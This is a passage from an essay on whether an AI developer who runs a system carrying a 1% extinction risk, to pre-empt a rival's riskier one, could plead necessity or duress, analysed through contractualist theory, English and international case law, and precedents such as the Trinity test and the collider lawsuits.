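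One can consistently think that the developer does something worse than the chemist and that only the chemist is a murderer. Homicide law classifies people by their relation to a death, and it has always been a poor measure of how much is at stake. A judge who extended the bar to the developer because extinction is so terrible would therefore be using it for a purpose it doesn't now serve.

### Complaints before the event

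Contractualism, a respectable moral theory, lends some support to the developer's remark that she asks little of each person. In the version that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person can object only on their own behalf, so we compare the strongest individual complaint against the act with the strongest individual complaint against the alternative. Small complaints aren't added together, however many there are.

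Contractualists disagree about how to treat complaints about risk. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defended an "ex ante" view, on which complaints are judged before the event. On this view, each person can complain of the harm she might suffer, discounted by her chance of suffering it.

In the usual kind of example, a disease will kill a million children unless doctors choose one of two vaccines and give it to all of them. The first vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second has no side effects, but each child has a 0.1% chance of dying because it fails. Most parents would probably choose the second, although about 1,000 children would die. The ex ante view supports that choice, because a 0.1% chance of death seems a smaller burden than the certainty of a paralysed leg.

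If we leave grief aside, the chemist and the developer are alike on this view. Each gives everybody a complaint about a 1% chance of death, and each can reply that her rival would have given them a stronger complaint. The number of people in danger doesn't matter either, because a 1% risk to one man and a 1% risk to the whole human race produce the same strongest complaint. If the developer may impose that risk on one man in return for some benefit to him, she may apparently impose it on everybody in return for the same benefit to each.

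*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) raises another problem for a fully ex ante view, which may end up recommending the same thing as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The paper treats this as half of a dilemma, since judging by actual outcomes instead makes it hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates. The worry about cost-benefit analysis fits the developer's case, where comparing a 1% risk with a 3% risk for each person is the same as comparing 82 million expected deaths with 246 million.

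The two methods give different answers when some people are in more danger than others. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses a tension that the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose noticed between saving the greater number and saving the people most at risk. Suppose a government can either rescue a trapped miner, who will otherwise certainly die, or spend the same money removing a 1% extinction risk. The miner's complaint is about a hundred times as strong as anyone else's. A strict ex ante contractualist would have to rescue him and leave the extinction risk in place.

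That is very hard to accept. John concluded that the ex ante view captures our intuitions in many cases of this type but may not fit all of them, and that it might be only part of an ethics of risk. Anyone who uses it in the developer's defence will need the other part too, because the ex ante view alone doesn't explain why extinction is worse than a mining accident.

### Complaints after the event

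Frick's critics prefer an "ex post" view, which judges complaints by what the victims end up suffering, but they still have to decide before they know what that will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Frank Jackson's example of a doctor choosing among three drugs for a skin condition. One will relieve it, one will cure it and one will kill the patient, but she can't tell which of the last two is the cure. Since she has to choose before she can find out, she ought to prescribe the drug that brings relief, although she knows that one of the others would turn out better.

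An ex post contractualist also decides beforehand, but she lets the people who will die complain about dying, whereas Frick would let them complain only about the risk. If the doctors use the vaccine that sometimes fails, about 1,000 children will die. Their complaint is much stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg, so she would have to choose the vaccine that paralyses a leg in all one million children. Many people will think this is a mistake, particularly if they are parents.

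The developer's case depends on how the theory treats probabilities. Zameska describes the ex post version of Scanlon's theory as counting the full value of an outcome, however unlikely it is. Someone the developer might kill therefore has the strongest possible complaint against her, but he has an equally strong complaint against her rival, who might also kill him. The 1% and 3% risks count equally, so this version gives no reason to prefer the developer's system to her rival's. The same would be true if the risks were 0.0001% and 99%.

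Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argued that many of the principles contractualists have proposed amount to adding up harms under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to the ordinary conduct that causes most unintended harm. The full-strength ex post view seems to belong to the second group, because almost any act might kill somebody.

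A more workable version discounts the victim's complaint by the chance that anyone will have it. The chemist's gas is practically certain to kill someone, so that person's complaint counts in full. The developer's system has only a 1% chance of killing anyone. In her case, this version gives the same answer as Frick's, because when everyone lives or dies together, each person's chance of dying is also the chance that anyone dies. Much of the dispute between the two camps concerns independent risks, so it has little effect on her plea.

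| Way of comparing the two | Chemist's gas | Developer's system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 82 million | 82 million |
| Strongest complaint before the event | 1% of a death | 1% of a death |
| Strongest complaint after the event, at full strength | A death | A death |
| The same complaint, discounted by the chance that anyone will have it | Practically a whole death | 1% of a death |
| Is a death virtually certain? | Yes | No |
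| Chance that humanity ends | Practically none | 1% |

### Named and statistical victims

People usually do more for a victim they can name. Hansson notes that societies pay far more per life to rescue trapped miners or provide heart transplants than to prevent deaths among people nobody can identify. He thinks the difference is hard to defend, since the suffering seems the same.

Hansson imagines three chemical substances, each of which causes cancer in five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. Substance A causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, so doctors can identify all five victims. Substance B raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, and nobody can tell which five it caused. Substance C raises the number of lung cancers from 100 to 105, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

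This would matter a great deal to a prosecutor, who normally has to prove that the defendant caused a particular person's death. The prosecutor could prove that for substance A. But for any one leukaemia patient, the chance that substance B was responsible would be only one in three, and for any one lung cancer patient, the chance that substance C was responsible would be under one in twenty. The manufacturer of B or C might know that it had killed people and still be safe from a homicide charge over any of them.

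By Hansson's rule of thumb, even the most sensitive studies may fail to detect an extra 1% lifetime risk of death from a disease that is already common. The risk in the chemist's case is also 1%, so if her gas worked slowly, through heart disease and lung cancer, it might kill 82 million people over a lifetime without anyone being able to prove it.

The victims of extinction are not statistical in this sense, because we know that everyone will die if the developer's system fails, even though we don't know whether it will. The developer knows that her own daughter would be among the dead. The chemist can tell herself that her daughter will probably be fine while 82 million strangers die, which may make it easier to open the valve but hardly reflects well on her. The developer's position is more like Malone's when he held the revolver to his friend's side, except that the chance of death is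 one in a hundred and everyone is exposed to it together.

Suikkanen objects in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that ex ante views give moral significance to irrelevant information about who people are. Suppose a blood test would show which 1,000 children the vaccine will fail. Before the test, each child has a complaint about a 0.1% risk. After it, 1,000 of them have a complaint about certain death, so on the ex ante view the doctors must switch to the vaccine that paralyses, although the number of deaths they expect has hardly changed. The doctors would therefore have a good reason not to run the test. This problem can't arise with a correlated risk. If the developer ran a test and learned who was going to die, she would learn that her system was going to kill everyone, which is clearly relevant.

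Suikkanen also objects that ex ante views lead to objectionable rules. A familiar example is a state that picks people by lot for fatal medical experiments, which save far more people than they kill. Before the draw, the scheme improves everyone's chances, so nobody has much of a complaint. After the draw, the guards have to drag a particular woman to the laboratory. The loser of a lifeboat lottery is in the same position. The developer never has to pick out a person and kill him, which is a real difference between her plea and Dudley's, and would be even if Dudley had drawn lots.

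### When nobody is left to complain

Extinction can wrong people even if no one survives to complain, just as Dudley wronged Parker by killing him. Contractualists ask what a person could reasonably object to, and 8.2 billion people are alive to object today. But extinction would remove everything that normally follows a wrongful death, including the trial, the apology and the compensation.

The loss of compensation matters to the argument because, as *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes, people often treat compensation as a necessary part of the case for allowing risky activities. We let lorries use the roads partly because an insurer will pay if one of them hits somebody. The paper mainly argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims of risky practices should receive reasonable compensation for the harm they eventually suffer, since a person with no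 good complaint beforehand doesn't obviously gain one through bad luck.

The chemist could at least promise to pay the families, although $1 million for each of 82 million deaths would come to $82 trillion. The developer can't promise compensation, because she would owe it only if everyone died, and then nobody would be left to receive it. She could pay people in advance for bearing the risk, but even $1,000 each would cost her $8.2 trillion. If the prospect of compensation helps make ordinary risks acceptable, she has to justify hers without it.

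Suikkanen's own proposal counts both the harm people suffer and the risk they have to live under. This gives all 8.2 billion people some complaint even if the system works perfectly, because they lived with a 1% chance that it would kill them. Endangerment offences rest on a similar idea. The complaint is strongest for people who know about the danger, since they may lie awake over it or decide not to have children. People who never hear about it lose less, though they could reasonably be angry if they found out.

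### Ten developers at 0.1% each

Suppose ten developers each run a system with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one system causes extinction is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or just under 1%. Each developer might say she is responsible for only a tenth of the danger.

That arithmetic is right, and a 0.1% risk is certainly less serious than a 1% risk. But the other nine don't count any further in her favour, because her system would carry the same 8.2 million expected deaths if they had all chosen other careers. She also can't assume that a tenth of the risk is a tenth of the wrong. *Non-consequentialist principles under conditions of uncertainty* (2023) gives reasons not to expect the seriousness of a wrong to rise in proportion to the risk, so a small risk may be worse or less bad than its percentage suggests.

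Jamrozik, Handfield and Selgelid (2016) ask in *Victims, vectors and villains* whether people who opt out of vaccination are morally responsible for the deaths of others. When vaccination rates fall, measles can return and kill infants and other people who can't safely have the vaccine. One refusal may make no difference, and often nobody can say who passed on the infection. The ten developers have less of an excuse, because each system creates its own 0.1% risk regardless of the others. They would be more like the refusers if the danger came from the race between the companies and not from any company by itself. Each developer would then add to the danger mainly by making the others hurry, and her share of the risk could be much larger than the risk from her own system.

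If the ten companies together built a single system that carried a 1% risk, none of them could claim to be responsible for only a tenth of that risk. When ten men push a boulder off a cliff on to a road, each has helped to do the whole thing.

Dividing the risk would not help any of the ten developers much in an English court, because recklessness there requires no minimum level of risk. A 0.1% risk within one year would also be ten times the limit that the Health and Safety Executive has suggested for the public. But if a hundred developers each created a 0.01% risk, each would be at that limit, and an inspector who checked them one at a time would find nothing to object to, even though together they would create a risk of about 1%. This is the adding-up objection again, except that a different person takes each risk. Governments deal with the same problem in fishing by capping the total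 catch and dividing it into quotas, but a criminal court trying one developer has no power to do that.

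## Compare those endangered with those to be saved

Dudley killed one person so that others could live, whereas the developer endangers the same people she hopes to save, including herself. This seems to answer Lord Mackay's objection in *Howe* to anyone choosing that one innocent person should die rather than another. The developer doesn't make that choice, because her system and her rival's will each kill either everyone or nobody.

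No court has decided a case quite like hers. The closest judgments are about victims who were going to die soon whatever the defendant did, and the closest official guidance is about driverless cars.

### The conjoined twins

In August 2000 a Manchester hospital asked the High Court whether it could lawfully separate conjoined baby girls, whom the judges called Jodie and Mary. According to the Court of Appeal's *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), each girl had her own brain, heart and lungs, but Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive. She survived only because Jodie's heart pumped blood to her through a shared artery. The strain would eventually make Jodie's heart fail and both girls would die, probably within three to six months. If the surgeons cut the artery, Jodie could expect a fairly normal life and Mary would die within minutes. The parents, devout Roman Catholics,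 would not agree to kill one daughter to save the other.

All three appeal judges allowed the operation. Lord Justice Brooke relied on Stephen's definition of necessity, finding that the surgeons would be avoiding an inevitable and irreparable evil, doing no more than was reasonably necessary, and causing no disproportionate harm. He also had to answer Coleridge's question about who could measure one life against another, and said the surgeons would not be selecting anyone because Mary was "self-designated for a very early death".

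He had found a similar idea in academic writing on the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987. An army corporal told the inquest that he and dozens of others had been in the water near the foot of a rope ladder. A young man, petrified by cold or fear, blocked it for at least ten minutes. The corporal finally gave orders to push him off. Nobody saw the young man again, and the others climbed to safety. John Smith, a leading criminal lawyer, thought a judge could easily distinguish this from *Dudley and Stephens*. Unlike Parker, the young man was stopping others from reaching safety, and he had in effect chosen himself as the victim by standing where he did.

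Lord Justice Ward instead reasoned that the doctors had a legal duty to each girl and could not fulfil one duty without breaking the other, so the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. He also thought that Mary, though blameless, was killing Jodie "as surely as a slow drip of poison". He compared the surgeons to someone who shoots a six-year-old boy who is firing at everyone in a playground. The boy is too young to commit a crime, but it is lawful to kill him in defence of the others.

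Neither judge's reasoning helps the developer much. She has no legal duty to build an AI system, so her duties don't conflict as the doctors' did. A 3% danger is hardly "inevitable", as Brooke's test requires. The people she endangers aren't threatening anybody. Her rival is comparable to the man blocking the ladder, but she doesn't propose to remove him. Instead, she would impose a 1% risk on people comparable to those waiting in the water.

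Ward also limited the decision tightly, so that nobody could use it to justify killing a patient just because the patient was dying. It applies only if saving one person is impossible without causing a second person's death, the second person's continued life will inevitably kill the first within a short time, and the second person cannot survive independently whatever doctors do. No one on Earth meets these conditions in relation to everyone else.

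### Prisoners who would have died anyway

Mary lost a few months of life. A defendant sometimes claims that his victims lost nothing, because somebody else would have killed them at the same moment.

The Bosnian Serb Army attacked the enclave of Srebrenica in July 1995. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*, soldiers separated the Bosnian Muslim men from the women and children, took the men to various sites and executed them. Erdemović, who was 23, belonged to a unit that shot about 1,200 men and boys at a farm. He estimated that he killed about 70 of them. He said that he had refused at first, and that his commander had told him to line up with the prisoners if he felt sorry for them.

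Erdemovic pleaded guilty before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which sentenced him to ten years in prison. On appeal in 1997, the judges held by three to two that duress "does not afford a complete defence" to a soldier who has killed innocent people (ICTY press release, *Erdemovic case*, 1997).

In their joint ICTY opinion, Judges McDonald and Vohrah of the majority surveyed the world's legal systems and found no consistent rule on the point, so they decided it on policy grounds, relying heavily on *Howe* and *Abbott*. They accepted the prosecution's submission that, even where killing one person may save ten, a court can have sound reasons to refuse a full defence and reduce the sentence instead. The English judges had worried about gangs. McDonald and Vohrah thought soldiers with automatic weapons were a greater concern, because the law of war exists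 largely to protect people who can't protect themselves.

In his dissent at the ICTY, Judge Antonio Cassese set four conditions for duress: an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm, no adequate way of avoiding it, a crime no worse than the harm threatened, and a defendant who had not brought the situation on himself. He agreed that a killer would usually fail the third condition, and perhaps always if he killed someone else to save himself. But by Erdemović's own account, the 1,200 victims would have died whether or not he took part, and refusing would only have added his own death.

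Cassese gave the example of a van driver who finds that he has unwittingly brought prisoners to their execution. The executioners order him to shoot one of the prisoners, so that he will be too implicated to talk, and threaten to shoot him if he refuses. Cassese thought it might be too much for society to expect the driver to die when his death would benefit no one.

Other courts had divided on this. In 1954 a court in Dortmund acquitted all but one of 19 members of a German police company that had shot 110 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto, accepting that they had acted under duress. Cassese cited the case in support, although he seriously doubted the facts in most of these German cases. The joint opinion mentions a Norwegian case that went the other way. The Nazis forced three policemen to take part in executing a man whom a special court had already condemned, and the policemen said they would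 have been shot alongside him if they had refused. The Norwegian court believed them but still rejected the defence.

Cassese seems right that a man in the van driver's position doesn't deserve punishment. The trouble is that people can so often make the same claim. Suppose a firing squad has ten men, and each correctly believes that the other nine will shoot if he refuses. Each can truthfully say that the prisoners would die even if he refused, although they might live if all ten did. AI companies that defend their work by pointing to one another are in much the same position.

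Cassese accepted that a court might find it "too speculative to assert that they [the victims] would have died in any event". That finding would defeat the developer's case if she relied on his argument. Erdemović's prisoners were almost certain to die even if he refused to take part, but the people she endangers have a 97% chance of surviving if her rival goes ahead instead. She would do better to argue that she improves everyone's chances of survival, whereas Erdemović improved only his own.

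### The hijacked aircraft

Passengers on a hijacked aircraft may also have only minutes to live. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let its defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was about to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them. The authorities first had to check the situation and try to warn or divert the aircraft.

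In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court held that this power violated the right to life and human dignity if innocent people were on board. According to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), the government also lacked the legislative competence to create it. The court rejected the argument that the passengers mattered less because they would soon die anyway, since the constitution protects a life however short it will be. It also rejected the idea that people consent to being shot down when they board an aircraft.

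Brooke had suggested something very different in *Re A*. He imagined a pilotless aircraft, out of control and running out of fuel, heading for a crowded town. Those inside would die in any event, so nobody would be choosing them for death by bringing it down on waste ground. It is hard to see how both views can be right about passengers who really are doomed. Brooke has the better of it if their deaths are certain, since they lose a few minutes and the town loses nobody. But a minister on the ground can't be sure that the passengers won't overpower the hijackers, and the German law gave him permission in advance for cases that nobody had yet seen. (The court left open how the criminal law should treat someone who shot the aircraft down anyway.)

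The German objection is that the state uses the people in the aircraft to save the people on the ground. This objection doesn't apply easily to the developer, because there is no second group that she uses the first to save. A German commission later worked out what difference that makes.

### Cars that lower everyone's risk

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, chaired by a former judge of the Constitutional Court. It had to consider what a driverless car should do if it can't avoid hitting somebody. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), prohibits choosing whom to hit by age, sex or physical condition, and says it is "prohibited to offset victims against one another". The commission considered it wrong to sacrifice one person in an emergency even if this was the only way to save several.

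The commission nevertheless accepted that manufacturers might program cars to reduce the number of people hurt. When the programmer writes the software, nobody knows who will be in an accident. If the software lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the person it will one day kill. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

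Suppose a country has 80 million road users, each with a 4 in 100,000 chance of dying on the roads in a year. Human drivers kill about 3,200 people a year. If driverless cars cut the risk to 1 in 100,000, they will kill about 800. Some of those 800 would have survived if people had gone on driving, but each of them had a better chance of surviving the year with driverless cars.

This is probably the best official support the developer will find. If her figures are right, she too lowers everyone's risk by the same amount, before anyone could know who will benefit. The commission also insisted that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who aren't involved in creating them. A car that protected its passengers by swerving on to the pavement would break that rule, however many lives it saved overall. The developer doesn't obviously break it, because the risk to a farmer who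 has never used a computer also falls from 3% to 1%.

There are two important differences, though. The commission compared driverless cars with human drivers, who already kill a known number of people each year, while the developer compares her system with one her rival has not yet run. The commission would also allow the cars only if they did less harm than human drivers, but the developer raises everyone's risk from zero tonight, before either company starts, to 1%.

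The commission was also thinking of thousands of separate accidents. If the software turned out to be worse than human drivers, the authorities would see this in the figures and could withdraw it. The developer's mistake would come to light only when it was too late to correct.

The commission could not agree about emergencies in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how to save as many as possible. It thought a different answer might be right in such cases and asked for more research. This leaves the developer without a clear answer, since she says her rival has already put everyone in that kind of danger.

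### The argument from each person's chances

The developer's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If an act lowers a person's chance of being killed, it is in that person's interest, other things being equal.
2. An act that is in the interest of everyone it endangers wrongs none of them.
3. Going ahead lowers everyone's chance of being killed from 3% to 1%.
4. Therefore, going ahead wrongs nobody.

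An example that Lord Goff gave in an earlier case, and that Brooke quoted in *Re A*, shows why this is attractive. A man who drags a stranger out of the path of an oncoming vehicle commits no wrong, although he uses force without asking. Suppose the vehicle had a 3% chance of killing the stranger and the fall onto the pavement had a 1% chance. The rescuer would still have done the right thing, even if the fall killed the stranger. Only one life was at stake, so he did not have to decide whether one life was worth more than another.

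Step 1 is harder to apply than it looks, because lowering the chance of a disaster doesn't mean sparing people from the same disaster. If the two systems would fail independently, there are four possibilities.

| | Rival's system would have killed everyone | Rival's system would have been safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's system kills everyone** | 0.03%: everyone dies either way | 0.97%: she kills people who would have lived |
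| **Developer's system is safe** | 2.97%: she saves everyone | 96.03%: everyone lives either way |

She is therefore about three times as likely to save everyone as to kill people who would have lived, which is a good ratio. But if her system does kill everyone, there is a 97% chance that they would have survived if she had stopped. Parker was likely to die before the others even if nobody had killed him, so in this respect the developer's victims would have a stronger complaint than he had.

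The developer also has a choice that some apparently similar defendants lack. Brooke quoted Glanville Williams's example of a pilot whose engine fails over a town. The pilot may come down in a street, killing a few pedestrians, to avoid a crowded stadium. He will kill someone whatever he does and can only limit the number. The developer can be sure of killing nobody if she stops, and any deaths would then be her rival's doing.

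Step 2 is also open to doubt. Suppose a mugger takes £10 from a man and points out that another mugger round the corner would have taken £30. The man is £20 better off, but he has still been robbed. The developer can reply that the mugger wanted the money, whereas she wants to protect people from something worse. That is a fair answer if it is her real reason, but less convincing if she would have built the system anyway and only noticed the rival afterwards.

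The third step holds only if the rival will be ready very soon. If his system is a year behind hers, roughly 60 million people would have died of something else before it could harm them. Going ahead raises their risk from zero to 1%, rather than lowering it from 3% to 1%, and about 600,000 of them die on average, each losing up to a year of life. That is far fewer than the 164 million expected deaths she would prevent, but these people are endangered to benefit others, which the German commission wanted to rule out. The problem doesn't arise in the running example because it assumes that the rival starts tonight.

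### Will her system keep the rival's out?

The third step also fails if the rival goes ahead regardless. People would then face both systems, and the developer would have made everyone less safe.

As before, *q* is the probability that her going ahead keeps the rival out. If *d* is the risk from her system and *r* the risk from his, the total risk is *r* if she stops. If she goes ahead, it is

total risk = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *r* × (1 − *q*)

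Going ahead is safer than stopping only if this is less than *r*. Rearranging gives

*q* > *d*(1 − *r*) / *r*(1 − *d*)

With *d* at 1% and *r* at 3%, the right-hand side is 0.0097 / 0.0297, or about 33%. When both risks are small, the right-hand side is roughly *d* divided by *r*, so a developer whose risk is a third of her rival's needs about a one in three chance of keeping him out.

| Chance that she keeps the rival out | Total risk if she goes ahead | Expected deaths compared with stopping |
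|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.97% | 80 million more |
| 25% | 3.23% | 19 million more |
| 33% | 3.0% | About the same |
| 50% | 2.49% | 42 million fewer |
| 75% | 1.74% | 103 million fewer |
| 100% | 1.0% | 164 million fewer |

One in three may not sound demanding, but it depends on several assumptions that mostly favour her.

The formula assumes that the rival will certainly go ahead if she stops. If there is only an even chance that he will, stopping carries a 1.5% risk. For her going ahead to reduce that risk, she needs about a 66% chance of keeping him out in the cases where he would have gone ahead. If the chance that he goes ahead is a third or less, her going ahead makes no one safer, even if she keeps him out every time.

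It also assumes she doesn't make him more careless. Suppose competing with her would lead him to skip some tests, raising his risk from 3% to 4% whenever both go ahead. The total risk with both systems is then 4.96%, and she needs about a 50% chance of keeping him out.

Her own figure matters just as much. If her system really carries a 2% risk, the threshold doubles to about 66%. If it carries 3%, she would have to be certain of keeping him out to break even.

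The assumption that the two systems would fail independently generally works against her. If every flaw that would make her system kill everyone would do the same in his, adding hers to his creates no new danger, and any chance of keeping him out is an improvement. If the two could never both fail, the threshold reaches its upper limit of exactly one third, which is close to the threshold for independent failures.

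Other rivals don't change the threshold, provided that she displaces only one and doesn't affect the rest, but they do reduce the difference she can make. With three rivals at 3% each, the total risk is 8.73% if she stops and 6.85% if she continues and is certain to displace one, a reduction of only about a fifth.

The developer might say that she doesn't need to keep the rival out, because he will copy her safety methods. His risk would then have to fall from 3% to about 2% to offset the 1% risk her own system adds. If he copied enough to halve his risk to 1.5%, the total would be 2.49%, the same as if she had an even chance of keeping him out. This may be more realistic than expecting him to give up, but a prosecutor would ask why she couldn't publish the methods without running the system.

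She will also find it hard to produce evidence for *q*. A company that launches first might attract the customers and investors its rival needs, or it might show them that the product works and bring in more money for everyone. A foreign government that wants the system for military reasons may not care who has the customers.

### Consent

Even if the developer lowers everyone's risk, she hasn't asked them. A surgeon may not operate on a conscious adult who refuses, even if the operation would cut the patient's risk of death from 3% to 1%. The patient's reasons may be religious or plainly foolish, but English law still respects the refusal. Lord Goff's rescuer didn't have to ask because there was no time, but the rescuer would have been in a weaker position if the stranger had seen the vehicle and told him to keep away.

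The developer could say that everyone would agree if they understood the choice, since nobody prefers a 3% chance of death to a 1% chance. This is probably true of most people who believe those are the only choices. Many would say there are others, and would refuse both in the hope that governments will stop both companies. Others won't believe her figures. Even if only one person in a million refused, that would be 8,200 people.

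We also can't infer consent from people's use of AI products. The German court refused to infer consent from boarding an aircraft, even though passengers have bought a ticket. Most of the people the developer endangers have never dealt with her company.

On the other hand, requiring everyone's consent would be too strict. A patient who refuses surgery risks only her own life, but if one person could stop the developer, that person's refusal would also impose a risk on everyone else, the rival's 3%. Road users don't each get a veto over driverless cars, and a town doesn't ask every resident before adding chlorine to its water. People usually accept such measures, even if reluctantly, because a body with some authority over them made the decision and they can vote against it next time.

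### Who may decide

The developer has no authority of that kind, and this seems to be the most serious objection remaining when the risk falls on everyone alike. It holds even if her numbers are correct. A bus passenger who drives better than the driver may not take the wheel just because doing so would lower everyone's risk, unless perhaps the driver is about to go off a cliff.

The numbers are also less likely to be correct if each company decides for itself. Suppose two companies each run a 2% risk, but each believes its own risk is 1% and the other's is 3%. Each expects to make the world safer by going ahead. If neither keeps the other out, the total risk is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, and either could have cut it to 2% by stopping. This can happen even if both are honest. Coleridge's worry about people judging their own necessity applies to both companies, although neither is choosing a victim.

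Official bodies have tried to keep this decision away from the people who profit from it. The German commission wanted a public authority to license and monitor driverless cars, and a legislature has to pass a law to make vaccination compulsory. Those bodies can be wrong, but they can also consider stopping everyone, which the developer cannot do. If a government licensed her system because it could not stop a foreign rival, her position would be much stronger, since people would at least know whom to hold responsible for the decision.

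Brooke made a similar point in *Re A*. He was not worried that doctors would abuse the ruling, because they would almost always have time to put the facts to a court before operating. The Manchester hospital had done so, and Jodie, Mary and their parents each had their own barristers. The hospital applied on 18 August and the Court of Appeal gave its decision on 22 September, five weeks later. A developer whose rival will start tonight can't wait that long, but one who has spent years building her system could have asked a court for a ruling much earlier.

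## Weigh the plea where no bar applies

Suppose the developer never asked a court for a ruling and now stands trial on a charge that allows duress and necessity as defences, such as public nuisance in England. The jury may hear all about the rival, but they still have to decide whether his 3% risk was a good enough reason for her to take the 1% risk.

Most versions of these defences include a test of proportion, which compares the harm the defendant avoided with the harm she caused or risked. Stephen's version is the easiest for her to meet, and section 34 of the German code is the hardest. On a charge of recklessness, a jury would make much the same comparison to decide whether a risk was unreasonable.

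### What she might claim to avoid

The developer's 1% risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. The table compares this with five things she might say she was trying to avoid.

| What she claims to avoid | What it would take to outweigh the 1% risk | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Her own death | Her life would have to count for more than 82 million others | No |
| Her firm's ruin | If the firm is worth $1 trillion, a life would have to be worth less than about $12,000 | No |
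| A rival state's dominance | If it is certain, it must be bad enough that people would run a 1% risk of death to escape it. If its chance is 10%, they would have to accept a 10% risk | Possibly |
| A war | A certain war would have to kill more than 82 million people, and a war with a 10% chance more than 820 million | Only if the war is very large and quite likely |
| A worse extinction risk | It must be above 1%. The rival's 3% means 246 million expected deaths | Yes, if she is likely enough to keep the rival out |

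A threat to the defendant's own life is the classic case of duress, but here the plea fails the proportionality test by a wide margin. If a gang threatened to shoot the developer unless she launched, a jury might pity her but could hardly find it proportionate to risk human extinction to save her own life.

The claim about a rival state is harder to judge, because that state could win without anyone dying. People have often accepted much more than a 1% risk of death to resist a conqueror, so the claim isn't absurd. But they were mostly risking their own lives for their own country, whereas the developer would impose the risk on everyone, including the citizens of the rival state, some of whom would be happy for their government to win.

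A war would have to be about as deadly as the Second World War and practically certain. She would also have to show that her launch would prevent the war, but a government that feared losing the race might start one because of the launch.

The worse extinction risk passes most easily because it is the same harm to the same people, but three times as likely. At these figures, she also needs more than a one-in-three chance of keeping the rival out.

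### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10 quadrillion future people on this planet. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore an expected loss of 100 trillion future lives.

Including these people makes no difference to the developer's main claim, because the rival's risk to them is also three times hers. It makes an enormous difference to her other claims. Even with only 100 billion descendants in prospect, a war would have to kill more than a billion people to outweigh her 1%. (Later generations might also suffer under a tyranny, so they count for something on that side too.)

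Future people probably belong in the moral sum. A farmer who floods his neighbour's field to save a village should count the harm to next year's crop as well as this year's, and it would be odd to ignore the whole human future. But the estimate of 10 quadrillion future people would outweigh everything else a jury had to consider. On that figure, a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction would be worse than 82 million certain deaths.

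Häggström now thinks it is impractical and unnecessary to bring future generations into arguments about AI, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act. That seems right for a court too. A judge could leave future generations out of the calculation and still tell the jury that extinction is worse than a war with the same number of expected deaths.

### The Trinity test

Physicists considered a risk like this before the first atomic bomb test, at the Trinity site in New Mexico in July 1945. Edward Teller, a scientist on the project, had suggested that the heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to set the whole atmosphere alight.

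Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes how Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project, went to Michigan to discuss the danger with the physicist Arthur Compton. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck quoted Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. She also reported that he would let the project go ahead only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million.

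There were about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so that limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. The developer's 1% risk is more than 3,000 times the limit. Compton's remark also counts against her. Almost everyone would have called his rival worse, and he still preferred losing. He continued the research while his colleagues worked out the risk, but research alone could not ignite the air.

Both the limit and the remark are open to dispute. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He denied that there had ever been a limit, because ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible. The calculations showed that the fireball would lose energy faster than fusion could produce it, however hot it became. Nautilus also doubts how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir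 almost word for word. (Any words she copied from the memoir would still be his.)

Trinity is no precedent for the developer if Bethe was right, because nobody who understood the physics was running a risk. If Buck was right, it is a precedent, but for a risk limit far below the developer's 1%.

Häggström thinks the physicists went ahead without being sure. He quotes the last sentence of a report by Teller and two colleagues, who found ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". He compares this with the technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and asked for more research. The comparison is good, but he dates the physicists' report to 1946, so the report is weak evidence of what they believed before the test.

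The history of the German rival is more damaging to the developer's case. German physicists doubted that they could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and never pursued one with much conviction. Germany surrendered two months before the test, but the Americans went ahead, partly because President Truman wanted to know whether he had a working bomb before he negotiated with Stalin. A prosecutor could use this to suggest that people who start a dangerous project because of a rival don't necessarily stop when the rival is gone.

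### The collider suits

Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border, feared that it might create microscopic black holes that would grow until they swallowed the Earth. Several of them sued before it started up. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) reviewed the suits and found that no court had yet decided whether the danger was real.

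A Swiss court dismissed one case because a treaty gives CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, immunity from legal process there. A suit to make the German government block full-power operation failed, and the plaintiffs appealed to the Federal Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in an email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, the plaintiffs argued that the US government should have prepared an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed their case because the government's funding and involvement were too slight for the law to require one. She accepted that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics.

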